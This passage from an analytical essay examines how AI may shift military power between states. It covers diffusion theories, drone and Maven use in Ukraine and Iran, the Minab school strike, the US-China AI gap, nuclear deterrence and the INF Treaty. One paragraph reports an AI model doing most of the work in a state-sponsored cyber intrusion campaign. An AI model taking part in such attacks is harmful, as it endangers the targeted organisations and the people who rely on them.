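North Korea is an awkward case for Horowitz's theory, as the Yale Review of International Studies points out, because it built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies. A state that feels threatened enough will find the money, and the theory largely leaves out how badly states want a weapon. The review also finds organisational capacity so loosely defined that the argument can become circular, with a navy's success taken as proof that it had the capacity. Andrea and Mauro Gilli had a related problem when they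 tested the theory on suicide bombing. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, they complain that Horowitz dismissed the size of a terrorist group as an inappropriate test. The theory is most useful when analysts can measure an organisation's capacity before they know whether it succeeded.

The theory's predictions for AI depend on whether a military use resembles commercial ones. Horowitz, in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, expects that most will. Project Maven, for example, an American programme that analyses drone video, draws on image-recognition methods that companies developed for other purposes. Countries with large armed forces and strong technology sectors should be able to copy such uses fairly quickly, partly because it helps to know that something is possible. Software that manages a whole battle has fewer commercial counterparts, so the research is more likely to be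 secret and the leading country should keep its advantage for longer.

Some uses of AI also require more organisational change than others. Software that finds missile launchers in photographs helps people do their existing jobs, but replacing piloted fighters with drone swarms threatens the pilots who run many air forces. Horowitz thinks this puts the United States at particular risk, because leading militaries are often slow to give up what made them successful. His example is the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously. The US Navy chose to follow it with a drone that refuels piloted aircraft rather than an armed one.

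### Leading sectors and broad adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, focuses more on economic power, which pays for military power in the long run. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues against the "leading sector" account of how countries rise. According to that account, a few new industries grow much faster than the rest of the economy in each industrial revolution, and the country that dominates them early earns exceptional profits and overtakes its rivals.

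Ding thinks this account pays too much attention to invention and to a few industries. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and have uses across the economy. They raise productivity only after many industries have reorganised around them, which can take decades. So the advantage goes to the country with the most people who can adapt the technology to ordinary work, even if the best inventors live elsewhere.

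He compares the two accounts across three industrial revolutions:

- In the first, the leading-sector account credits Britain's rise to cotton textiles and steam. Ding gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery through many trades. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and repair machines.
- In the second, Germany dominated the chemical industry and made nearly 90% of the world's synthetic dyes before 1914. But the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American firms used to make everything from sewing machines to cars, and to the wide supply of mechanical engineers.
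- In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't. American businesses adopted computers more widely, and American universities trained far more software engineers.

The German and Japanese cases are a serious problem for the leading-sector account, but they are weaker evidence for Ding's own theory, because the United States also had more people, land and natural resources than either rival, and Japan suffered a financial crash around 1990. Daniel Drezner, in a roundtable on the book in Asia Policy (2025), calls Ding's answer "provocative albeit unsatisfying".

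The theory implies that having the best frontier AI model matters less than getting good models into factories, hospitals and government offices, and that the gains will take a long time to arrive. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and about half by 1920. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, points out that factories at first used electricity as a direct substitute for a central source of mechanical power. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

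### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

A country that falls behind can catch up quickly only if it can copy the leader. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that copying advanced weapons has become much harder. Scholars had often assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they can use the leader's research without paying for it. Gilli and Gilli accept that Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to *Dreadnought*, but they think modern fighters are harder to copy because they have far more parts, and far more ways for those parts to interfere with one another.

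Small faults matter more in a system as complex as a modern fighter. An engine with a 0.1% chance of failure is not good enough for a single-engine fighter, as the Gillis explain in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019). Software adds many more faults. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis use a rate of 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code, which would mean 5,900 defects in a million-line program. A modern fighter has several million lines. Stolen blueprints don't show how to find and fix all of these defects. That knowledge comes from experience, and much of it stays with the teams that did the work. *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (The Diplomat, 2019) says that if the Gillis are right, the advantage of being first may be growing.

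China has made a lot of progress since the Gillis wrote. It now has more than 300 J-20 stealth fighters and builds 100 to 120 a year, according to 19FortyFive's *What China's 300 J-20 Stealth Fighters Cannot Do*. The J-20 entered service in 2017, about eleven years after the American F-22, and the early ones used Russian engines. Germany needed less than three years to answer *Dreadnought*. The comparison supports the claim that imitation has become slower, but the delay was temporary, and at its current rate of production China has largely caught up in quantity. These figures don't measure how the J-20 would perform against an F-22.

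Horowitz also thinks stealth is an outlier, because it has been harder to copy than almost any other military technology of the past few centuries. A trained AI model is easier to copy than a stealth fighter, because the model is a file that a spy could copy in full. The Gillis' argument applies better to weapons that combine a model with sensors, radio links and protection against jamming, and better to an uncrewed fighter than to a cheap drone.

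### Prediction and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the international security scholar Jon Lindsay doubt that better AI will be enough to give a state a military advantage. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth, such as how much risk to civilians is acceptable to destroy the tank.

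When a good becomes cheaper, demand rises for the things people use with it, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that the falling price of machine prediction likewise makes good data and human judgment more valuable. Automation works best where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics. In intelligence and planning, data may be plentiful, but people still have to decide what matters. A clear goal combined with poor data is dangerous because a weapon can follow its instructions perfectly and kill the wrong people. Strategy and command usually have neither good data nor a clear goal, so people keep their advantage there.

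Which states gain depends on personnel as well as machines. If commanders can specify in advance what to do in each situation, AI lets them concentrate decisions at the top. Commanders can seldom do this in war, so junior officers will often have to notice when a system's data no longer fit the place where they are fighting. Goldfarb and Lindsay wonder whether the Chinese armed forces have the technical skill, flexibility and experience for this. Horowitz argues that records of Chinese consumers will not train a battlefield system, whereas decades of American military operations might provide useful data. An enemy can also corrupt the data, or change tactics so that predictions based on old data fail.

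Besides winning battles with a weapon, a state can use it to obtain concessions without fighting. In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) explains why this may be difficult with AI. A rival will concede more only if it knows that the balance of power has changed, but many uses of AI depend on surprise, and revealing them gives the rival a chance to prepare. Sending robots may also make a state look unwilling to lose soldiers. Lindsay cites evidence that militants subjected to drone attacks carried out more terrorist attacks on civilians.

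Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is strongest on questions of value, such as how many lives an island is worth, which no amount of intelligence data can settle. Their argument is weaker where "judgment" means a practical skill, like noticing that a report is unreliable, because AI systems can learn skills. They wrote in 2020, when they could still describe nearly every impressive AI result as successful prediction.

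### Offence and defence

Even when both sides acquire a technology, it can change who benefits by making attacks easier or harder. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. One measure of it is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar a defender spends.

The balance between attack and defense depends on who has the technology and how much of it. Horowitz notes that the machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it, but contributed to the stalemate of the First World War when both sides had it along with barbed wire. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), argue that the balance can also reverse when two sides with the same technology both invest more. Two small armies on a long border leave gaps that an attacker can use, but if both armies grow enough, the defender can cover the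 whole border.

They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same chance, *p*, of finding any one of them. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found and repaired it. If the two searches are independent, the attacker can expect to find 10 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected number of usable flaws |
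|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.1 |

At first, better tools help the attacker, even though both sides have them. Past 50%, further improvement helps the defender. Real defenders have a harder time, because users install fixes late and programmers keep adding code with new flaws. But defenders also have advantages, such as access to their own source code.

If AI follows this pattern, a state that wants to overturn the existing order may have its best opportunity during the middle stage, and states that mainly want to protect what they have would benefit from getting through it quickly. The pattern won't hold for every weapon. Enough drones might exhaust a defender's missiles, for example, if each missile costs far more than the drone it shoots down. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is still a reason not to assume that a technology that favours attackers at first will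 always do so.

### First mover, fast follower or broad adopter?

These theories conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different periods. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, radios and aircraft, but the German army had found a better way to combine them, and France fell within weeks. Horowitz's theory explains this kind of advantage. Over the whole war, industrial strength counted for more. The United States built roughly 300,000 military aircraft, more than twice as many as Germany. A country that is slow to adapt its armed forces can still win through broad economic strength if it survives long enough to use it.

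Horowitz and the Gillis disagree about how quickly a rival can follow. Horowitz has the better case so far on AI models, since DeepSeek matched the approach behind OpenAI's o1 within months. The Gillis may still be right about the most complex weapons that contain those models. AI could therefore favour fast followers in software and first movers in aircraft and submarines.

Ding's disagreement with the leading-sector account is harder to settle this early. If the leading-sector account is right, the countries where the AI companies are based should pull ahead even when firms elsewhere use equally good models. If Ding is right, a country with few AI companies could do very well by adopting foreign or freely available models throughout its economy, though any models it buys are available only as long as the supplier keeps selling. A government whose armed forces depend on a rival's models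 would be taking a considerable risk, which is a reason to want some capacity to build them at home.

### If AI does the research

All of these theories assume that people do most of the inventing, engineering and organising. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old rate. When the last of the planned American *Columbia*-class submarines went on its first deployment, the science would already be fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be at the end of the submarine's life.

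Faster research could make a small lead much more valuable. Suppose a country with a six-month lead starts doing research ten times faster, and its rival does the same six months later. In those six months the leader makes five years of progress at the old rate. Although the rival is still only six months behind in time, the leader's knowledge is now years ahead. Pruet and colleagues mention two widely read essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, that examine how even a small early lead could become decisive.

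Horowitz wrote that an AI able to write other algorithms and work in many fields would give its first owner a substantial advantage. Frontier models can now do both, and no country has kept that ability to itself. But an AI that does most of the research on its own successors would be a bigger step. Turning five years of research into military power within six months would also depend on factories, test ranges and supplies of materials. New software can reach an army in days, but a new submarine takes years to build, however good the design is.

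Automated research would also make copying easier. AI that finds software defects and works out how a system fits together could replace some of the experience that the Gillis consider hard to acquire. It would help the leader too. But both sides would still have to run an engine for thousands of hours to see what breaks, so the advantage of experience would probably shrink faster in software than in engines.

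Ding's theory may need the biggest revision, because a large supply of engineers matters less if a model can do an engineer's work. A country could then make up for weak technical education by buying compute or access to someone else's models. Broad adoption would still help, because hospitals and factories would have to change how they work, but that might take years rather than decades.

AI could also do some of the organisational work, such as drafting doctrine, designing exercises or connecting incompatible systems. That would help armed forces that lack expertise more than those that have it but don't want to change. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mostly on assimilation, and compared the problem to offering a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Better engineering would not have saved the X-47B, which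 had already shown it could land on a carrier when the navy chose a refuelling drone instead.

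## Is AI already shifting military power between states?

Armed forces have used AI heavily in two large wars, in Ukraine and Iran. In both, the side with far more money and weapons failed to achieve its aims. The United States had the better AI in Iran and still could not force a settlement. Ukraine has used AI to help hold off a much larger army. Both wars also involved huge numbers of cheap drones, so it is easy to credit AI with effects that came from mass production and human pilots.

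### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine builds and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, according to *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) by Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and film director. He also cites President Zelensky's forecast of ten million drones in 2026, or more than 27,000 a day. Artillery and bombs caused most casualties in 2022 and 2023, but drones now cause 70 to 80% of Russian casualties.

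The hit counts come from Ukraine, which claimed more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025, or about 67,000 a month, and nearly 180,000 hits in May 2026. Ukrainian units submit video of their hits to earn points that they can spend on equipment. The video requirement makes hits harder to invent, but the points give units a reason to overcount.

Drones have turned the front line into a strip about 20 miles wide where anything that moves is likely to come under attack. Armoured columns can rarely cross it, and Russian infantry tend to advance in very small groups. By Ferguson's figures, Russia was losing about 35,000 soldiers a month by the middle of 2026, recruiting about 29,000, and no longer gaining ground.

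Most of these drones still have a human pilot, who steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The radio link often fails close to the target because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind a hill. If the pilot has already marked a target, software can then keep it in view and fly the drone into it without further instructions. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar's study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that such guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%.

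That is a big improvement, but few drones had it in 2025. In July, Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, enough for less than 1% of the more than four million drones Ukraine expected to build that year, though other firms sell similar kits. Software that finds its own targets is less mature. A Ukrainian developer named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because soldiers camouflage the rest. Both armies also avoid jamming without AI by flying drones on a long, thin fibre-optic cable.

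Cheap drones, human pilots and wartime industry therefore explain most of what changed at the front. AI has contributed more to intelligence, where software sorts satellite images, drone video, hacked street cameras and phone data to find targets almost as soon as they appear. It is probably doing more of the drone guidance too. However, Russia also mass-produces drones, and Ukraine's have helped it stop a larger army but not drive that army out.

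### Maven and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day, according to a White House count in Michael Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Officers chose many of those targets with the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and is built by the data company Palantir.

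CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the system is used to find and strike targets. Image-recognition models scan video from drones and satellites and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An officer selects one, and the software compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel. The officer then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. A large language model, Anthropic's Claude at the time of the attack, helps analysts ask questions about documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

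In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance that a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

CSIS also says that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. This claim needs care, because American and allied aircraft flew about 1,700 sorties over Iraq on one day in March 2003 without Maven. A sortie is not the same as a target, but the figure shows that a well-prepared air force could already deliver a very large first strike. Maven probably matters more once the targets prepared in advance run out and a small staff has to keep finding new ones.

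Maven is fast, but it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since the exercises, but gives no newer accuracy figures.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other reports give death tolls as high as 175.

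The Minab school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. Walls, separate entrances and a playground had appeared years before the attack. Some American intelligence analysts noticed the changes, but the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Unni Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation.

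Bloomberg also reported that Maven then included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost people to cuts, did not assess the site (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

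Earlier reports had blamed people. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. American forces have also made similar mistakes before. Rebecca Crootof (2026), writing in Lawfare, recalls the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

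These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct the database, and Maven reproduced the error. The software also cut the time needed to prepare a target list from hours to minutes, which left people less time to notice a playground at the site. By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings, so the software's exact role was still uncertain.

There is little evidence so far that AI targeting spares civilians, as its supporters often say it will. *Maven's dawn* (Namir Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that the early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

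### What the strikes on Iran achieved

American forces could find and destroy targets very quickly, but they could not make the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, safe for shipping. On 15 June the American and Iranian governments announced a preliminary agreement to end the war and reopen the strait. Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk reported that the agreement left Iran's nuclear programme to later talks (*Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*, 2026). The agreement collapsed in July. In late September Iran was still blocking the strait and the United States was blockading Iran, according to MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026).

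Iran had the easier task because it only had to make the passage look too dangerous or expensive for merchant ships, while the United States had to make it reliably safe. Even before the June agreement collapsed, mines, transit fees and damaged infrastructure hindered normal traffic, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery* explained. AI can't remove all of those obstacles by choosing targets faster.

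American superiority did have some effect. The blockade was choking Iran's economy and gave Tehran a reason to negotiate. But a blockade depends on a large navy, and navies were imposing blockades centuries before computers existed.

Charles Ferguson thinks the United States lost a war with Iran that it should have won, because its forces were built around expensive crewed aircraft and ships. He argues that with tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day, it could have destroyed far more of Iran's launchers and perhaps kept the strait open. He may be right that the United States had too few drones. But no country has defended a busy shipping lane with large numbers of coordinated drones, and their use over land in Ukraine is limited evidence of how well they would work against sea mines.

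### Cyber power

As far as anyone outside the intelligence agencies can tell, private companies have made some of the most important discoveries in cyber operations before governments did. Companies had AI that was good at finding software flaws even before Anthropic's Mythos. In an August 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

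A government can use a frontier model without building one. In November 2025, the American company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude's output sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work.

In a potentially more serious development, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards, meant to withstand quantum computers, are not affected.

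On 2 December, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to those standards. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the discovery did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

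A state that can secretly read a rival's messages gains a great deal, as Britain did by breaking German codes in the Second World War. The joint statement removed much of the secrecy by telling every government that some current cryptography is weak. Rivals can now quickly adopt the new public standards and look for the same weaknesses themselves. If American agencies learn the methods, their advantage will last until rivals finish switching. It will last longer for messages the agencies have already recorded, because new cryptography can't protect those.

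The US government also depends on the goodwill of firms it does not control. In 2026, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and told its vendors to remove Claude. But Claude had powered Maven's language features, and CSIS quotes the Pentagon's chief technology officer as saying that switching to other models on classified networks was not easy.

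### The American lead over China

Estimates of the American lead over China in frontier models mostly range from a few months to about a year. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put it at three to six months in June 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the gap was "several months or more". By June, Charles Ferguson described the Chinese industry as approaching parity.

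These people did not all measure the same thing. A gap on published tests is also weak evidence of which army can use its models better. Chinese companies have narrowed the gap partly by training their models on American models' answers, a method called distillation. Chan thinks this explains only some of their progress, because Chinese researchers have also published real innovations.

The American lead in chips is much larger. A US export control official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By April 2026, Chan reported, Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its latest chip that year, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000. But each of these chips is considerably less powerful than the best ones from the American company Nvidia. The former US official Chris McGuire estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025)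 that Huawei's output of AI computing power would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

McGuire was arguing for keeping export controls on China, and his projections depend on how many working chips Chinese factories can make. Chinese firms can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, so they use older ones that produce more defective chips. They still aim to raise production of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, from 20,000 to 100,000 within one to two years. Chan expects export controls to slow China for now but perhaps speed up its chip industry in the long run.

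China is far ahead in making drones. Ferguson expects Chinese companies to build 8 to 15 million in 2026. A Pentagon plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 military drones by 2027. These figures overstate the military gap because many of the Chinese drones are for photographers and farmers, but factories that make civilian drones can often make military ones.

Ferguson also says that China leads the world in swarm-control software, and cites displays of more than 30,000 drones. These displays are weak evidence about combat because the drones usually fly preprogrammed routes without being jammed or shot at.

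Neither the United States nor China has a clear overall lead. American companies have better models and much more compute, while China could probably replace lost drones faster in a long war. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little battlefield data of its own.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI would change the balance of power most dangerously if it threatened a nuclear state's ability to retaliate. Such states hide some of their weapons on submarines and mobile trucks. AI could help an enemy find them by comparing huge numbers of satellite images or picking out a submarine's faint traces from the noise of the sea.

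Even after an attacker finds a mobile missile launcher, the launcher can move before a warhead reaches it. Suppose a satellite spots a missile truck just as the attacker launches a warhead that takes 30 minutes to arrive. At 40 km/h, the truck could be anywhere within 20 km by then, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys any truck within 3 km, the attacker would need more than 40 to cover that area. Roads and hills limit where the truck can go, so the attacker might need far fewer. But to use just one or two, the attacker would have to keep the truck in view and redirect the warheads in flight.

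Submarines pose a similar problem because the attacker has to find all of them. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one, the chance of destroying all ten is about 60% (0.95^10). At least one would survive in the other 40% of cases, and a single American *Ohio*-class submarine can carry 20 missiles. This calculation assumes the ten searches are independent, but a breakthrough in detection might expose every submarine at once. Britain often has only one missile submarine on patrol, so numbers would protect it less.

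James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, could make such an attack reliable. In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that an attacker could never test the whole plan in realistic conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a bomb. A leader who ordered the attack would risk losing whole cities by relying on software that had never carried one out.

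This argument is strong where both sides have large arsenals, but weaker for a country with few launchers, especially if it can't afford many decoys. Even where the argument holds, leaders may still be afraid. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that they act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so a state might attack to stop a breakthrough that was never going to work.

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never helps states find enemy submarines. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that faster warfare will leave leaders less time to think, while their staff give them options generated by software. Autonomous weapons might also attack sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke retaliation.

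### Will AI help strong states or weak ones?

Ferguson thinks AI strongly favours major powers if they are willing to reorganise their armed forces. Nuclear weapons aside, he expects military power to depend on drone factories, AI and data centres, training data from real wars, and the political ability to overcome resistance from established industries and military services.

| State or region | His forecast | Main reasons |
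|---|---|---|
| China | Most likely winner | Drone factories, resources and near-parity in AI, but little combat data |
| United States | Uncertain | Leading AI companies and combat experience, but few drones and old-fashioned forces |
| Western Europe | Loser | Weak in AI and drones, and mostly short of recent war experience |
| Russia | Loser, and worst placed of the major powers | Weak technology sector and the flight of skilled people |
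| Ukraine | Rising power | Inventive companies, skilled engineers and the best battlefield data |

He discloses substantial investments in AI, including stakes in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, and limited partnerships in six venture capital funds that specialise in AI. Nvidia in particular would benefit if governments took his advice and built massive data centres for their armed forces. These interests are a reason to look closely at his evidence, but they don't make his argument wrong, and he does criticise the technology sector for weakening export controls.

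In his two main examples, Ukraine has held off Russia and Iran has held out against the United States, although he expects AI to favour the larger power. He attributes both outcomes to the larger power's incompetence. That is plausible in each case, but his theory becomes very hard to test if any defeat of a large state counts as incompetence. Large organisations are also often slow to change because of their size.

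Others expect AI to spread power to weaker states and even to small groups. Fearon thinks the main danger from AGI is that it could help more people make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or spread propaganda that tears societies apart. Anyone can already download capable models for free and buy drone parts. Ferguson accepts much of this. He expects many second-tier powers to acquire serious AI and drone forces, and thinks AI-enabled terrorism will probably follow.

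The wars so far suggest that AI's effect on the balance of power depends on what a state is trying to do. Iran kept ships out of the Strait of Hormuz without matching American AI, and Ukraine inflicted extremely heavy losses on advancing Russian forces despite having a smaller economy. Conquering and holding territory takes far greater resources, so a large state's factories and data centres should matter more there. If so, AI and cheap drones could make weak states harder to defeat without making them great powers.

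### Could a lead in AI become permanent?

Forecasts of a permanent lead rest on the idea that AI will improve itself. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how the first project to build a far more capable AI might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. This prospect now looks less remote. Leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they "could be close to automating AI research", as the Arms Control Association notes.

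Automated research would make a small lead more valuable. The table shows how much more valuable, assuming one country stays six months behind another on the same path.

| Time for AI's ability to double | Leader's advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The numbers in the table are only an illustration, because "ability" has no agreed unit. The leader's advantage shrinks again when progress slows, and a rival that keeps going should eventually reach the same limits. To stay ahead for good, the leader would have to act while the gap lasted, for example by sabotaging the rival's data centres, buying up scarce chips, or forcing the rival to stop.

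The first objection is that AI might not improve itself that quickly. Better algorithms may become harder to find, and both human and AI researchers still need compute to test their ideas. Weapons would also take time to build. Someone who believes in a permanent lead can answer that AI would speed up construction too, particularly with better robots. But construction would probably not speed up as much as software.

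Rivals can also copy a leader's AI models. A spy might steal a trained model, or a company might use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of another. A leader could keep its best system secret, but it would lose some of the revenue and practical experience it gets from letting people use it. So far, copying has kept Chinese companies within months of American ones despite their shortage of chips. That may change if AI takes over most of the research, which people have directed until now.

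Nuclear weapons also limit what a lead in AI can achieve, because a country that has them could destroy its rival's cities even if its own economy and AI were much weaker. Fearon concludes that even an enormous lead would not make it safe to invade such a country. The leader might still dominate trade or win smaller wars, but it could not simply dictate terms.

A rival's leaders also have a strong reason to attack the data centres first if they believe that they have only a few months before they fall behind for good. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that they may be similarly tempted if they fear losing their nuclear deterrent. Such an attack could start a war even if the belief behind it were mistaken.

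## How did the treaty on intermediate-range missiles work?

Supporters of limits on AI weapons often cite the INF Treaty, which grew out of a dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union that began in the 1970s. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987, and it collapsed in 2019.

### The SS-20 and NATO's response

In the second half of the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying a new missile, the SS-20. The older SS-4 and SS-5 had one warhead each and burned liquid fuel, which took crews a long time to load. The SS-20 burned solid fuel, travelled on a 12-wheeled truck and could carry three warheads about 5,000 km. It could hit almost any target in western Europe, probably within 15 minutes of launch, but could not reach the American mainland.

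European governments feared that an American president might let Europe fall to a Soviet invasion rather than fire missiles from American soil, which would invite the destruction of American cities. In *Europe in a Multipolar Missile World*, a 2019 paper for the Egmont Institute in Brussels, Hellendorff explains that this fear of "decoupling", together with public pressure, made the allies insist on arms control talks.

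NATO ministers adopted a "dual-track" decision on 12 December 1979. They would prepare to base 572 new American single-warhead missiles in western Europe from December 1983, and meanwhile the United States would offer to negotiate. The U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* counts 464 cruise missiles, which fly low like small pilotless aircraft, and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles.

The Pershing II worried the Soviets most, because it was very accurate and could reach the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes. Its official range of 1,800 km was too short to reach Moscow, about 2,000 km from the missile's West German bases, but Soviet planners doubted that figure. They feared losing their leaders and command posts before anyone could order a response.

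### Six years of negotiation

President Reagan announced his opening offer in November 1981. Under this "zero option", the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. Many critics thought he had chosen an offer Moscow was bound to refuse, since he was trading missiles that had not yet arrived in Europe for missiles already in place.

The Soviet Union proposed a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft on each side, with British and French forces counting towards the Western total. That would have left little room for new American missiles. Washington wanted equal worldwide limits for the two superpowers alone, because the Soviet Union could move SS-20s from Asia back to Europe in a crisis.

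In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the mountains near Geneva. Each side would keep 75 launchers in Europe. Each Soviet launcher would carry one SS-20 with three warheads, for a total of 225 warheads, and each American launcher would carry four single-warhead cruise missiles, for a total of 300. The United States would give up the Pershing II, and the Soviet Union would freeze its SS-20s in Asia at 90. Both governments rejected the plan.

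On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament approved deployment, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day. The two governments did not negotiate on these missiles in 1984, while American units took up their bases. Talks resumed in March 1985 and covered three subjects that the governments had agreed to treat as connected: intermediate-range missiles, long-range weapons, and defence and space.

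Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader that month. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan agreed to limit each side to 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles worldwide, with none in Europe. Gorbachev also accepted intrusive inspections in principle. But he made the whole package depend on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal.

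Gorbachev dropped that condition on 28 February 1987, when he offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. He then proposed eliminating shorter-range missiles as well, and in July he agreed to give up the missiles in Asia that the Reykjavik formula would have let him keep. West Germany separately promised to dismantle its 72 Pershing IA missiles. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988.

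### What the treaty banned

The treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Those with ranges above 1,000 km were classed as "intermediate-range" and the rest as "shorter-range". The ban applied whether a missile carried a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so inspectors did not have to prove which kind was inside. It did not apply to missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft.

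Negotiators also had to define range, since a missile can fly less far than its maximum. The treaty defined the range of any new ballistic missile as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it, and the range of a cruise missile as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. If one missile of a type fell within the banned range, all missiles of that type did too.

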